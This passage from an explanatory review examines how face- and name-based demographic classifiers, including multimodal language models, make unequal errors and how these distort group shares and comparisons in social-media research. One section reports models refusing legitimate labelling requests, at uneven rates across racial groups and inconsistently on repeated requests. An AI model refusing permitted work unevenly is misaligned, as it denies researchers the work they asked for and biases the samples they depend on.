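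The gender results are not split by skin tone. The only results that combine race and gender are for face verification, and error rates on that task do not carry over to gender labelling. In verification, Gemini scored lowest on Asian women, at 80%, and scored 94.5% on Black women. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also tests verification and finds that ethnicity affects false matches more than gender does.

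Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested small, open models on 1,988 FairFace pictures, 142 for each combination of seven races and two genders. The best model, InternVL2.5-8B, chose the same race as FairFace's annotators for 69% of the faces. Every model had trouble with Latino and Southeast Asian faces. Models often labelled Latino faces as White or Indian, and two of them labelled between 73% and 84% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian.

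The researchers also cropped each picture in two ways, one tight around the face and one with more of the surroundings. With the tight crop, MMaDA-MixCoT was right for 69% of women and 92% of men. With the looser crop, its gender gap was 0.1 points. Another model, LaViDa-Dream, was more accurate for women by 13 points with the tight crop and by 6 with the looser one. Both models build an answer by filling in blanks over several passes. Three conventional models, which write an answer word by word, had gender gaps of about three points or less. The people were the same in both crops, so a model's gender gap depends partly on how the researcher prepares the pictures.

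The main results give gender accuracy for women and men and race accuracy for each race, but not gender accuracy for combined groups such as Black women or Latino men. A wider comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), also finds that large models are more accurate on average but that their accuracy still differs between subgroups. None of these tests reports a general model's gender accuracy by gender and skin type combined, as *Gender Shades* did for three face services. The newest commercial models they cover are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken both.

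### Refusals and "unknown" answers

General models sometimes refuse to label a face. *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of 5,000 questions about faces, includes 1,500 on bias and fairness. GPT-4o answered 47% of those correctly, compared with 70% for the best model, largely because it often refused to answer. The benchmark's accuracy score therefore combines wrong answers and refusals, which affect a study differently. A wrong label puts a person in the wrong group, while a refusal removes the person from the sample.

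Refusals also vary with the model and the task. GPT-4o matched the annotators on race for 85% of the X profiles, so it cannot have refused many of those requests. In Elobaid's tests, no model refused or failed to give a valid answer to any question about an image.

Some models also refuse requests more often for one group than for another. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) found such differences in two of six older or smaller models. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of requests about pictures of Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 49% for Middle Eastern people to 65% for Asian people. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of requests for any group.

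Refusals at Qwen2-VL's rates would leave a sample that was half Asian and half Black 43% Asian. Differences in face detectors' performance by skin type would shift such a sample by less than half a percentage point. However, Liao and colleagues asked the models to describe people or guess their personality, not to label their race. They also used only ten AI-generated pictures per group, though the differences persisted when they repeated the test with ten real photographs per group.

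The wording of a prompt can change how often a model refuses to classify the same picture. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to classify gender in pictures with one face, and added a persona, such as a straight or a transgender person, to the prompt. The published version, *Refusal as silence* (2026), reports more refusals for transgender and non-binary personas. This difference relates to the identity stated in the prompt, not that of the person in the picture.

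Repeating a request can change the result too. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each request five times to GPT and Gemini models. GPT refused more often and less consistently than Gemini, sometimes complying with a request it had refused before. The requests were for altered images rather than labels. If refusals of labelling requests are also inconsistent, two runs of one study could keep different users, and a researcher who resends refused requests will end up with a larger sample than one who doesn't.

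An "unknown" answer is more useful than a refusal if the model gives it for faces that people also find ambiguous. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) builds this option into a labelling system for a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Three multimodal models labelled a sample by perceived gender and race, and the researchers trained their own classifiers on the labels the models agreed on. The training data included 25,000 pictures that all three models had marked "unclear". The researchers then compared the classifiers' labels with human labels on 648 pictures. Using only the labels the models agree on removes many chance errors, but the new classifiers still learn any mistake that all three models make.

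Discarding the "unknown" users has the same drawback as a confidence threshold, because it removes more people from whichever groups are harder for the model to label. A study needs to report the share of "unknown" answers and refusals for each group in its validation sample, because researchers cannot tell from the labelled data who is missing.

### Whether names and posts move the errors to other people

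A face service that has only a photo may mislabel a woman with short hair, whereas a general model can avoid this error if it also has her name, such as "Michelle". But names can mislead too, and name-based tools also have uneven errors. When given only names, GPT-5 often confused Hispanic users with White users, and Asian users with those in the "Other" category. Yang and colleagues attribute this to people who use English or culturally neutral names online. Adding biographies and posts reduced the confusion.

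The people most at risk of a wrong label may therefore change with the input, for example from women with short hair to Hispanic users with English names. The X study labelled the same accounts with and without pictures, so it had the data to examine this, but it did not publish the changes by race and gender together.

Inferring gender from posts creates a further problem for studies of what people post. The prompt included an instruction to consider the topics, interests and tone of the posts, and Yang and colleagues explain that women may post more about fashion and relationships and men more about sports and politics. A woman who posts about politics is then more likely to be labelled a man than a woman who posts about fashion is. If a study uses those labels to compare men's and women's topics, some of the difference it finds will come from the labelling method.

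Researchers can avoid most of this by leaving the posts out of the prompt, which seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. With names, biography and picture but no posts, the GPT model correctly labelled gender for 98% of users and race for 84%. Adding three posts left the gender figure at 98% and raised the race figure to 85%.

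## How unequal errors distort estimated group shares

Many social-media studies use demographic labels to estimate a group's share, such as the percentage of a hashtag's users who are women or the percentage of US Twitter users who are Asian. Such an estimate can be accurate despite many wrong labels if the mistakes offset each other, and it can be far off even when the software is over 90% accurate. The estimate depends on how many of the group's members the software misses, how many other people it wrongly adds, and how large the group is, all of which aggregate accuracy combines into one number.

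### What an accuracy figure averages

Aggregate accuracy is the average of the subgroups' accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. Error rates combine in the same way. The parliament portraits that Buolamwini and Gebru used in 2017 were 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. With Microsoft's error rates for these subgroups, the average error is:

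(0.213 × 20.8%) + (0.250 × 6.0%) + (0.233 × 1.7%) + (0.303 × 0.0%) = 6.3%

That matches the overall error rate in the paper. Darker-skinned women account for 4.4 of the 6.3 points.

The people who assemble a test set therefore also choose how much weight each group's error rate gets. The table below applies each service's 2017 error rates to the mix of people in two older face datasets, Adience and IJB-A. For Face++, it uses the corrected error rate of 9.8% for lighter-skinned women.

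| Mix of people | Share of darker women | Microsoft accuracy | Face++ accuracy | IBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament portraits | 21.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 94.9% |

IBM's overall accuracy rises seven points between the first row and the last, although it labels no subgroup more accurately. Face++ is more accurate than IBM on two of the mixes but less accurate on Adience, where lighter-skinned women are the largest subgroup. These figures are calculations rather than test results, and real accuracy on the two collections would also depend on their photographs.

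The overall error rate and a group's share of the faces together limit how high that group's error rate can be. If 2.7% of all labels are wrong and darker-skinned women make up 7.4% of the faces, their error rate can be at most 2.7 ÷ 7.4, or about 36%. Microsoft's actual error rate for this group, 20.8%, is well below that limit and so is compatible with an overall accuracy of 97.3%.

### From error rates to a measured share

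Let p be a group's true share of the users, r the classifier's recall for the group, and f the fraction of everyone else who wrongly receive the group's label. The measured share, q, is then:

q = p·r + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the members whom the classifier labels correctly, and the second counts the outsiders it adds. Subtracting the true share gives the size of the distortion:

q − p = (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − r)

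The error in a group's estimated share is the number of outsiders wrongly added minus the number of members missed, divided by the sample size. When there are only two categories, the overall error rate is the sum of these two numbers divided by the sample size. Accuracy therefore limits how large the distortion can be but doesn't determine its size or direction. If 90% of gender labels are correct, the measured share of women could be anywhere from ten percentage points too low to ten points too high.

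The hypothetical classifier introduced at the start labels 15% of women as men and 5% of men as women. It would label 37% of people as women in a sample that is 40% female, and 13% in a sample that is 10% female. The errors cancel only when women are 25% of the sample, because 15% of 25 and 5% of 75 are both 3.75. The same software can therefore undercount women in one conversation and overcount them in another. A researcher who compared the two samples would also measure a difference of 24 percentage points instead of 30.

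The number of users does not appear in the formula, so a larger sample does not reduce the distortion.

Face classifiers can also overcount women. *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies* (2020) used one to count faces in films and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Of the faces labelled female, 65% belonged to women, while 84.5% of those labelled male belonged to men. At these rates, the software overcounts women whenever it labels more than about 31% of the faces female. The overcount was larger for older films than for recent ones, so a real rise in women's share of the faces would have looked smaller than it was, even if the average error across all the films had been negligible. The researchers adjusted their counts, which they could do only because they had checked the two labels separately.

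Ignoring label errors can change a study's conclusions as well as its percentages. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) tested whether collections of face photographs represent women and men equally across age groups and skin types. The tests allowed for errors made by the software that labelled the faces. When the researchers repeated the tests as though the labels were perfect, some results changed.

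### A gender gap produced by the software

Suppose that women are half of a platform's darker-skinned users and half of its lighter-skinned users, and that Face++ labels everyone with its 2017 error rates. It labels 65.5% of the darker-skinned women and 0.7% of the darker-skinned men as women. The measured share of women among darker-skinned users is:

(0.5 × 65.5%) + (0.5 × 0.7%) = 33.1%

For lighter-skinned users, the corresponding rates are 90.2% and 0.8%, and the measured share is 45.5%. The study would report a 12-point gap where none exists. It would also report about two men for every woman among the darker-skinned users, which readers might try to explain by who feels welcome on the platform.

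The overall accuracy would give researchers little reason to suspect a problem. If 13.7% of the users had darker skin, Face++ would be wrong for 17.6% of them and 5.3% of the rest, giving an overall error rate of 7.0%, or 93% accuracy. Jung and colleagues also measured 93% accuracy for Face++ on Twitter profile pictures in 2018, so a study that cited their figure could not have ruled out a false gap of this size.

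In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini measured error rates from 0.5% to 4.1% for Face++'s four subgroups. At those rates, the measured share of women would fall between 48% and 50% in both skin-tone groups, so the false gap would shrink to at most two points.

That improvement applies to the parliament portraits. Results were less encouraging in the 2019 test of four services on everyday photographs. The table applies the error rates from that test to groups in which half the people are women.

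| Service | Measured share of women, White users | Black users | Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Amazon | 48% | 47% | 49% |
| Face++ | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| IBM | 47% | 40% | 42% |

Every figure should be 50%. Microsoft's estimate is closest for Black users, although it made more than twice as many gender errors on Black faces as on White ones. It mislabelled Black women and Black men at nearly equal rates, so the errors offset each other in the total. For White users, nearly all its errors were women labelled as men. A study that needed only the gender split would therefore have had a slightly better estimate for Black users, despite their less accurate labels.

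These examples illustrate the mechanism, and their figures are not suitable for adjusting a published study. The 13.7% above is the proportion of US Twitter users whom Face++ labelled Black in the trending-topics study, used here as a plausible size for the smaller group. Skin type and race are different, so a division at type IV would put many South Asian users in the darker group and some Black users in the lighter one. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type for their audit partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones, and because racial categories vary between countries and over time.

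Error rates may also differ among darker-skinned users. Muthukumar (2019), in *Color Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy From Face*, raises the possibility that broader ethnic differences matter more than skin type alone. If so, the rates for African parliamentarians may be a poor guide to those for South Asian or Latin American users with equally dark skin.

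Profile pictures can change the balance of errors too. When An and Weber checked Face++ against words in profile texts, it had labelled as female 82% of the self-described wives and mothers and 14% of the husbands and fathers. At those rates, a half-female sample would appear 48% female, and 84% of the labels would be correct. In the example based on the 2017 portraits, 93% of the labels were correct, but the measured share of women across all users was only 44%. The less accurate labels give the better estimate because the women labelled male and the men labelled female nearly cancel out. An and Weber did not divide their users by skin tone, so darker-skinned women could still be undercounted.

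### How many US Twitter users were Asian

The share formula is most useful when a published result looks odd. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues counted 18.3% of US Twitter users as Asian, nearly four times the census share of 4.8%.

Suppose that 6% of the users were Asian and that Face++ recognised 90% of them. Correct labels would then account for 5.4 points of the measured share. To produce the remaining 12.9 points, Face++ would have to label 13.7% of the other users Asian. Together with the Asian users it missed, these mistakes would make up 13.5% of all race labels, well below the 21% error rate in the study's own check of 100 pictures.

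Other true shares could also produce a measured share of 18.3%. For each one, the table gives the error rate that would do so if recall stayed at 90%.

| True Asian share | Other users mislabelled Asian | Share of "Asian" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 14.7% | 24% |
| 6% | 13.7% | 30% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 49% |
| 15% | 5.6% | 74% |
| 18.3% | 2.2% | 90% |

The 100 pictures could have narrowed this range considerably. About 13 of them should have shown a non-Asian person whom Face++ had labelled Asian if the true share was 6%, but only about two if it was 18.3%. Chakraborty and colleagues had the labels needed to count these cases but reported only the overall accuracy.

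When the census shares of White, Black and Asian residents are scaled to total 100%, as the Face++ shares do, the population is 80.6% White, 14.0% Black and 5.3% Asian. Face++ found 67.9%, 13.7% and 18.3%. Its Black share is close to the census figure, but its White share is about 13 points lower and its Asian share about 13 points higher. This would be expected if Face++ labelled many people Asian whom the census counts as White, though greater use of Twitter by Asian people could produce a similar pattern.

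The close match for Black users is little evidence that their labels are accurate. If 14% of the users were Black, and Face++ recognised 70% of them but also labelled 4.5% of everyone else Black, the measured share would again be 13.7%. Three in ten Black users would be missing from the group, and nearly as many people who were not Black would be included instead.

Mislabelling is not the only possible explanation for the high Asian share. Asian people may have used Twitter more than others did. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled tweets rather than accounts, so the data would also exaggerate the Asian share if Asian users tweeted more often. Some profile pictures show celebrities, and fans of a Korean pop group who use a singer's photograph would add to the Asian count whatever their own race. But celebrities and memes together made up less than 3% of the sample of one-face pictures that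 Jung and colleagues checked by eye. The 4.8% census figure is also slightly out of date, because it is from 2010 and the tweets are from 2016.

Differences in who posts a clear portrait could also have raised the Asian share, but only by a limited amount. The one-face rule and the loss of changed pictures reduced about four million users to 1.7 million. If 6% of the four million were Asian, those 240,000 users would make up only 14% of the final sample even if the procedure had kept them all. This selection alone could not raise a true share of 6% to 18.3%, but it could explain part of the increase, and mislabelling could explain the rest.

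People who belong to none of the three races can't fully explain the estimated Asian share on their own either. They make up 10.2% of the census population. If they were equally common on Twitter and Face++ had labelled all of them Asian, the estimated Asian share would have reached only 15.0%.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that their findings agree with a Pew Research Center survey published in November 2016, but they quote no figures from it. The question would also be hard to settle with an ordinary survey. Going by the census share, a random sample of 1,500 US residents would include about 72 Asian people. If a quarter of them used Twitter, the estimate for Asian users would be based on about 18 people.

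Mislabelling probably explains much of the excess. For the fourfold over-representation to be real, Face++ would have to have rarely mislabelled other people as Asian, even though it got one race label in five wrong on these pictures. The paper's figures do not allow a more exact estimate of the Asian share.

The labelled Twitter users differed from the census even more in age. People aged 40 to 64 were 33.2% of the population but 9.3% of the labelled users, and people aged 65 and over were 13.5% of the population but 0.2% of the labelled users. Some of this gap must be real, because Twitter's users were younger than the country as a whole, but 32% of the age groups Face++ assigned were wrong in the check on 100 pictures.

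The errors could hide most middle-aged users. If a quarter of users were middle-aged, and Face++ recognised 30% of them and gave the same label to 2.4% of everyone else, it would measure a middle-aged share of 9.3%. In that scenario, 19% of age labels would be wrong, well below the 32% found in the check. Similarly, if 2% of users were 65 or over and Face++ recognised 10% of them, their measured share would be 0.2%. Nobody has published Face++'s recall for these age groups on Twitter pictures, so the scenarios show only that the age figures are compatible with a considerably older set of users.

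### Errors measured against self-reported identity

The studies of face labels rarely asked the people in the pictures how they identified. Research on software that infers demographics from names has better evidence of how people identify. For *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) emailed about 140,000 authors in sociology, economics and communication to ask for their gender, race and other traits. They compared the answers of 19,924 scholars with the labels that four gender tools and four race tools assigned to their names.

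Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars. It mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, and it mislabelled every non-binary person because its only categories are male and female. Given the numbers of women, men and non-binary people in the sample, the error rates work out to about 6.6% for women and 1.9% for men.

The effect on the overall share of women is small. Women made up 41.1% of the scholars in the comparison, and the tool's labels would give a share of roughly 40%. The difference is small because the error rates were low and because the tool counted some men with names more common among women as women, which partly offset the women it missed.

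The same tool fails badly for Chinese scholars. Lockhart and colleagues found that it mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. A group of Chinese scholars in which half were women would appear to be 35% female:

(0.5 × 57%) + (0.5 × 13%) = 35%

This false shortfall of 15 points is larger than the one that Face++'s 2017 rates would produce between lighter- and darker-skinned users, even though the name-based tool behind it is more than 95% accurate overall. Databases of English-language articles write Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, which removes information about gender that more training data cannot restore. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become "Zhang, Wei".

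The race tools had similar problems. The best of them, predictrace, was wrong for 14% of scholars overall and for less than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. For Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, it was wrong 55% to 80% of the time, even though a label counted as correct if it matched any race the person had chosen. If a tool correctly labels at most 45% of a group that makes up 10% of a population, those correct labels add at most 4.5 points to the group's measured share. The measured share will match the true one only if the tool also mislabels enough people from other groups as members of this group.

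Name-based tools can also distort shares because the population they learn from differs from the one under study. They typically look up how common a name is among women and men in a reference list, such as US birth records. Lockhart and colleagues point out that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, 56% of the whole association and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A person called Leslie is therefore more likely to be a woman in the sex and gender section than in the mathematical sociology section, but the tool classifies every Leslie the same way. It would probably undercount women in the sex and gender section and overcount them in mathematical sociology.

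Only 14% of the people contacted took the survey, and the participants are academics who publish in English. Lockhart and colleagues expect the overall error rates to differ in other populations, but think the rates for subgroups such as Chinese women are likely to change less. Only the overall rate depends on the mix of people, because it is a weighted average of the subgroup rates.

### What happens when software keeps only the most probable label

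Most of these tools calculate a probability for each category and return the most probable one. This step can distort shares even when the probabilities are right. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool that classifies by first name would label every Leslie a woman. Among 100 Leslies, it would count 100 women instead of 77.

In a larger invented example, 600 of 1,000 voters have a 5% probability of being Black, 300 have a 40% probability and 100 have a 90% probability. If the probabilities are correct, these groups contain 30, 120 and 90 Black voters, for a total of 240. But only the last 100 people are labeled "Black", so the minority's measured share is 10% instead of 24%. The labels are 84% accurate, and no other way of assigning them from these probabilities would be expected to be more accurate.

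In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a US voter file sold by the company TargetSmart. The file contains race probabilities for each voter and a single label derived from them. North Carolina asks people about their race when they register to vote, so the researchers had self-reported answers for 6.4 million voters. They left out about 2.3 million who had not answered.

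The number of voters labeled Black was 28.2% lower than the 1,447,516 who had described themselves as Black. The paper's abstract gives this difference as "28.2% points", but it is a relative figure. Black voters made up 22.7% of the people in the comparison, and their measured share was 6.4 percentage points lower. White voters were overcounted by 10.1%, again in relative terms.

Two problems caused the undercount of Black voters. Their probabilities were too low, so adding them up without assigning labels would have produced a count 16.3% below the true one. Keeping only the most probable label removed a further 11.9% of the true number. For Asian voters, adding up the probabilities would have produced an overcount of 10.8%, but keeping only the most probable label turned this into an undercount of 20.1%.

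Better calibration would remove only the first problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% probability of being Black are Black. Dong and colleagues prove that the most-probable-label rule can distort shares even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that the rule cannot inflate a group's share by more than the average probability that the classifier places on categories other than the true one. If the classifier is always certain and right, that average is zero and the rule causes no distortion. If names and addresses carried no information about race, the classifier would give every voter the same probabilities, and the rule would label every voter in the state White.

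The study also compared the rule with other ways of turning probabilities into labels. The last column of the table shows the sum of the differences, in percentage points, between each group's measured and true shares.

| Labelling rule | Accuracy | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Label only people with a probability of 80% or more | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Give everyone the most probable label | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
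| Choose labels so that the totals match the summed probabilities | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Draw each label at random according to the probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |

The most accurate labels give the worst estimates of group shares. The 80% threshold leaves 32.1% of voters without a label, and these voters are disproportionately from minority groups. Drawing labels at random mislabels many more individuals, but the mistakes roughly cancel out. The third rule, which Dong and colleagues propose, labels everyone jointly and improves the shares as much as random drawing does, with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining error of 7.4 points comes from the probabilities, which no labelling rule can correct without other information. For a study that needs only the shares, the researchers recommend using the probabilities directly instead of assigning labels.

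The rule can also exaggerate differences between places. The voter file's probabilities depend partly on where people live, so a Black voter in a mostly White area receives a higher probability of being White than someone with the same name in a mostly Black area. Keeping only the most probable label then counts many Black voters in mostly White counties as White, which makes those counties appear even more White than they are.

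Users of commercial face services had little chance to avoid this problem. Face++ returned only one race for each face. In the trending-topics data, its average confidence in that race was 86%, and researchers could not add up probabilities without knowing how the remaining 14% was divided among the other races.

This labelling rule usually shrinks small groups, which makes the high Asian share on Twitter harder to explain. If Face++ still put 18.3% of users in the Asian category, then either the sample contained a much larger proportion of Asian people than the population did, or the software's scores leaned towards "Asian" for many people who were not Asian.

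## How unequal errors distort comparisons between groups

Many studies use demographic labels to compare groups on an outcome, such as how many followers people have or what they post about. If a classifier mislabels equal numbers of women and men, the total for each group is still correct, but the errors can distort the comparison because each labelled group now contains people who belong in the other.

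### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Suppose that 60% of a platform's men and 50% of its women have more than 1,000 followers, a gap of ten percentage points. If a classifier labels some women as men and some men as women, the mislabelled women lower the figure for the group labelled "man" and the mislabelled men raise the figure for the group labelled "woman". A study that uses these labels therefore measures a gap of less than ten points.

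The size of the loss is easy to calculate if the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group. In this example, that means the women whom the software labels as men are as likely to have 1,000 followers as the women whom it labels correctly, and likewise for men. Let a and b be the true averages for groups A and B, and let P_A and P_B be the precision of the two labels. Then:

average of people labelled A = P_A·a + (1 − P_A)·b

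average of people labelled B = P_B·b + (1 − P_B)·a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured difference = (P_A + P_B − 1) × (a − b)

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, a paper on training software to treat groups equally when the group labels contain errors. If the two precisions add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the measured difference is zero. If they add up to less than 1, the measured difference changes direction.

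The hypothetical classifier introduced at the start, with 91% accuracy, had a precision of 92% for women and 90% for men. It would preserve 82% of a true difference, so a gap of ten points would appear as 8.2. When only 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to women, its accuracy rose to 94%, but its precision for women fell to 65%, and it would preserve only 64% of the difference. A researcher choosing a classifier for a comparison should therefore look at the sum of the two precisions, not at accuracy. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives equivalent advice, to minimise the total contamination of the two groups.

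Classification errors distort comparisons most when a group is small. If 6% of US Twitter users were Asian and Face++ labelled 18.3% as Asian, only about 30% of those labels would be correct. A comparison between users labelled Asian and everyone else would then show less than a third of the true difference.

With three or more categories, even errors unrelated to the outcome can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 50% of Black users, 50% of White users and 30% of Asian users have more than 1,000 followers. If Asian people make up 10% of those labelled Black but 1% of those labelled White, a study that uses these labels will measure 48% for Black users and 49.8% for White users. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives the general relationship, which depends on the true group shares, the measured shares and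 the whole table of error rates. The classifier's accuracy for Black and White users is not enough on its own to predict the error in a comparison between them.

### A false difference between skin tones

Shrinkage distorts comparisons more when its size varies between the groups in a study. Suppose the ten-point gap between men and women is the same among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned users, each skin-tone group is half female, and Face++ labels everyone's gender at its 2017 error rates.

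| | Darker-skinned users | Lighter-skinned users |
|---|---|---|
| Women among those labelled "man" | 26% | 9% |
| Men among those labelled "woman" | 1% | 1% |
| Popular accounts among those labelled "man" | 57.4% | 59.1% |
| Popular accounts among those labelled "woman" | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Measured gap | 7.3 points | 9.0 points |

The study would falsely conclude that being a man brings a smaller advantage to darker-skinned users and that darker-skinned men are slightly less popular than lighter-skinned men. Both errors would come from the darker-skinned women whom Face++ had labelled as men. The calculation uses the corrected error rate of 9.8% for lighter-skinned women. With the printed rate of 6.0%, the second gap would be 9.3 points and the false contrast would be larger.

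A large sample makes this mistake more convincing. With 100,000 users in each skin-tone group, the false difference of 1.7 points would be more than three times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

The two measured gaps could differ by at most 0.7 points at the error rates the re-audit found after Face++'s 2018 update. The error rates from the 2019 test on everyday photographs imply larger distortions. The next table applies those rates to a true gap of ten points in groups with equal numbers of men and women.

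| Service | White users | Black users | Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Amazon | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Face++ | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| IBM | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

Microsoft's classifier estimated the share of women among Black users almost perfectly because its errors for Black women and Black men nearly balanced. When its labels are used to compare men and women, however, the same errors make its result for Black users the worst of its three results.

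A fixed number of errors distorts the measured gap between two groups slightly less when all the errors fall on one group. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) prove this for groups of equal size in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. If Face++ had spread its errors among darker-skinned users evenly, mislabelling 17.6% of the women and 17.6% of the men, the measured gap would have been 6.5 points instead of 7.3. The false finding about skin tone arises because the software makes more errors in total for darker-skinned users, not because its error rates differ between women and men.

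### When errors are related to the outcome

Mislabelled women may differ from other women, although this section has so far assumed that they don't. Popular accounts often have clear, professional portraits, which are easier to classify, so the software could mislabel mostly women with few followers. But if many of the popular women in a sample are athletes with short hair, the software could mislabel popular women more often.

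In this example, the sample has 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group is popular. The software labels every man correctly and mislabels 20 women, so its accuracy is 90% in every row of this table.

| Women labelled "man" | Popular among "women" | Popular among "men" | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 popular, 10 not | 50% | 50% | No gap |
| 5 popular, 15 not | 56% | 46% | Women ahead by 10 points |
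| 15 popular, 5 not | 44% | 54% | Men ahead by 10 points |

Errors like these can also reverse a real difference. If 60 of the 100 men were popular, men would actually lead by ten points, but the pattern in the second row would make women appear to lead by two. The audits report errors by gender and skin tone, not by popularity, so they don't show which pattern is more common on Twitter.

The appearance of mislabelled people can also affect comparisons of what people post. For example, if a classifier tends to mislabel women who wear no make-up, the women it mislabels probably post about beauty less than other women. Suppose that 40% of women and 10% of men post about it, but only 10% of the women labelled "man" do. If the software mislabels one woman in five and no men, the study will measure a gap of 37.5 points, although the true gap is 30. The formula for unrelated errors gives a gap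 of 25 points.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines group labels made by applying a cut-off to a probability, such as counting anyone with a probability above 80% of being White as White. Such labels can exaggerate an advantage if, among people who truly belong to the same group, those with a higher probability of belonging to the advantaged group also have better outcomes. *ℓBISG* (2026), which predicts race from names and addresses, gives a formula for the bias that does not assume the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The formula requires the average outcome of the people mislabelled in each group, which a researcher who has only the labels cannot know.

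Awasthi and colleagues found that a gender classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it measured a gap between groups. They trained seven classifiers on a standard dataset of adults' jobs, marital status and income, and used each one to audit a program that predicts who has a high income. According to the true gender labels, the program recognised high earners of one gender 11.5 percentage points more often than those of the other. The seven classifiers were between 82.7% and 84.5% accurate, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. Six of the seven estimates were too high, and the least accurate classifier gave the closest one.

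The gender classifiers and the income program used much of the same information. A woman in a male-dominated occupation would be more likely to get the wrong gender label and probably more likely to get a high income prediction. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed that the condition required by the shrinkage formula did not hold in these data. Face classifiers use different information, but hair, make-up and picture quality could link their errors to an outcome in a similar way.

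### A 92% accurate classifier with two wrong answers

Label errors can do more than weaken a result, so a difference that is significant despite them may not be real. Researchers sometimes treat these errors as a minor problem because they assume errors can only weaken a result. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call this assumption a widespread misconception. It holds for a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to anything else, but most studies use more complicated models.

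One study demonstrates the problem using Perspective, a classifier from a Google sister company that rates whether comments are toxic. Perspective agreed with human judgements on 92% of the study's 448,000 comments from news sites. But it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity, though this correlation was only 0.12.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran two analyses, each with both Perspective's labels and human labels. In the first, they tested whether comments that disclose the writer's identity receive more or fewer likes, allowing for toxicity. Perspective's labels hid a direct relationship between disclosure and likes that appeared with the human labels. In the second, they tested what predicts toxicity. Perspective's labels produced a small, spurious negative effect of likes that was not detectable with the human labels.

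These are text labels, but the statistics are the same for labels from faces. Gender is often a control variable in social-media studies, and errors in a control variable can create false effects for other variables. Suppose that posting about technology has no effect on followers, but 80% of technology posters are men, compared with 40% of other users. As before, 60% of men and 50% of women are popular, and the software labels one woman in five as a man. A researcher who compares only users labelled "man" will find that 59.5% of the technology posters are popular, against 57.7% of the others. This gap arises only because women make up a larger share of the users labelled "man" in the second group.

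Simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues included stronger versions of both problems. A classifier with 72% accuracy, whose errors were unrelated to the outcome, biased the estimated effect towards zero. Another, with 74% accuracy, made errors that depended on the outcome, which reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Researchers could not have predicted this reversal from the accuracy figures alone.

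They also reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used supervised machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier's mistakes might introduce measurement error, and just one used a method to correct for it. The review did not cover studies of profile pictures, and its sample came from earlier reviews, so it describes common practice rather than every study in the field.

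### What happens when software acts on the labels

Some software uses demographic labels to change outcomes as well as to measure them. A fair-ranking algorithm reorders a list, such as one of job candidates, so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the whole list. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how wrong labels affect such an algorithm.

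The researchers tested an algorithm developed at LinkedIn on rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. If a group makes up 20% of the candidates, the algorithm puts at least two of its members in the top ten and at least four in the top twenty. The researchers compared the results from labels they treated as correct with those from five labelling tools, four based on names and one, DeepFace, based on faces. The labels treated as correct were self-reported for gender and the majority judgement of three crowd workers for race.

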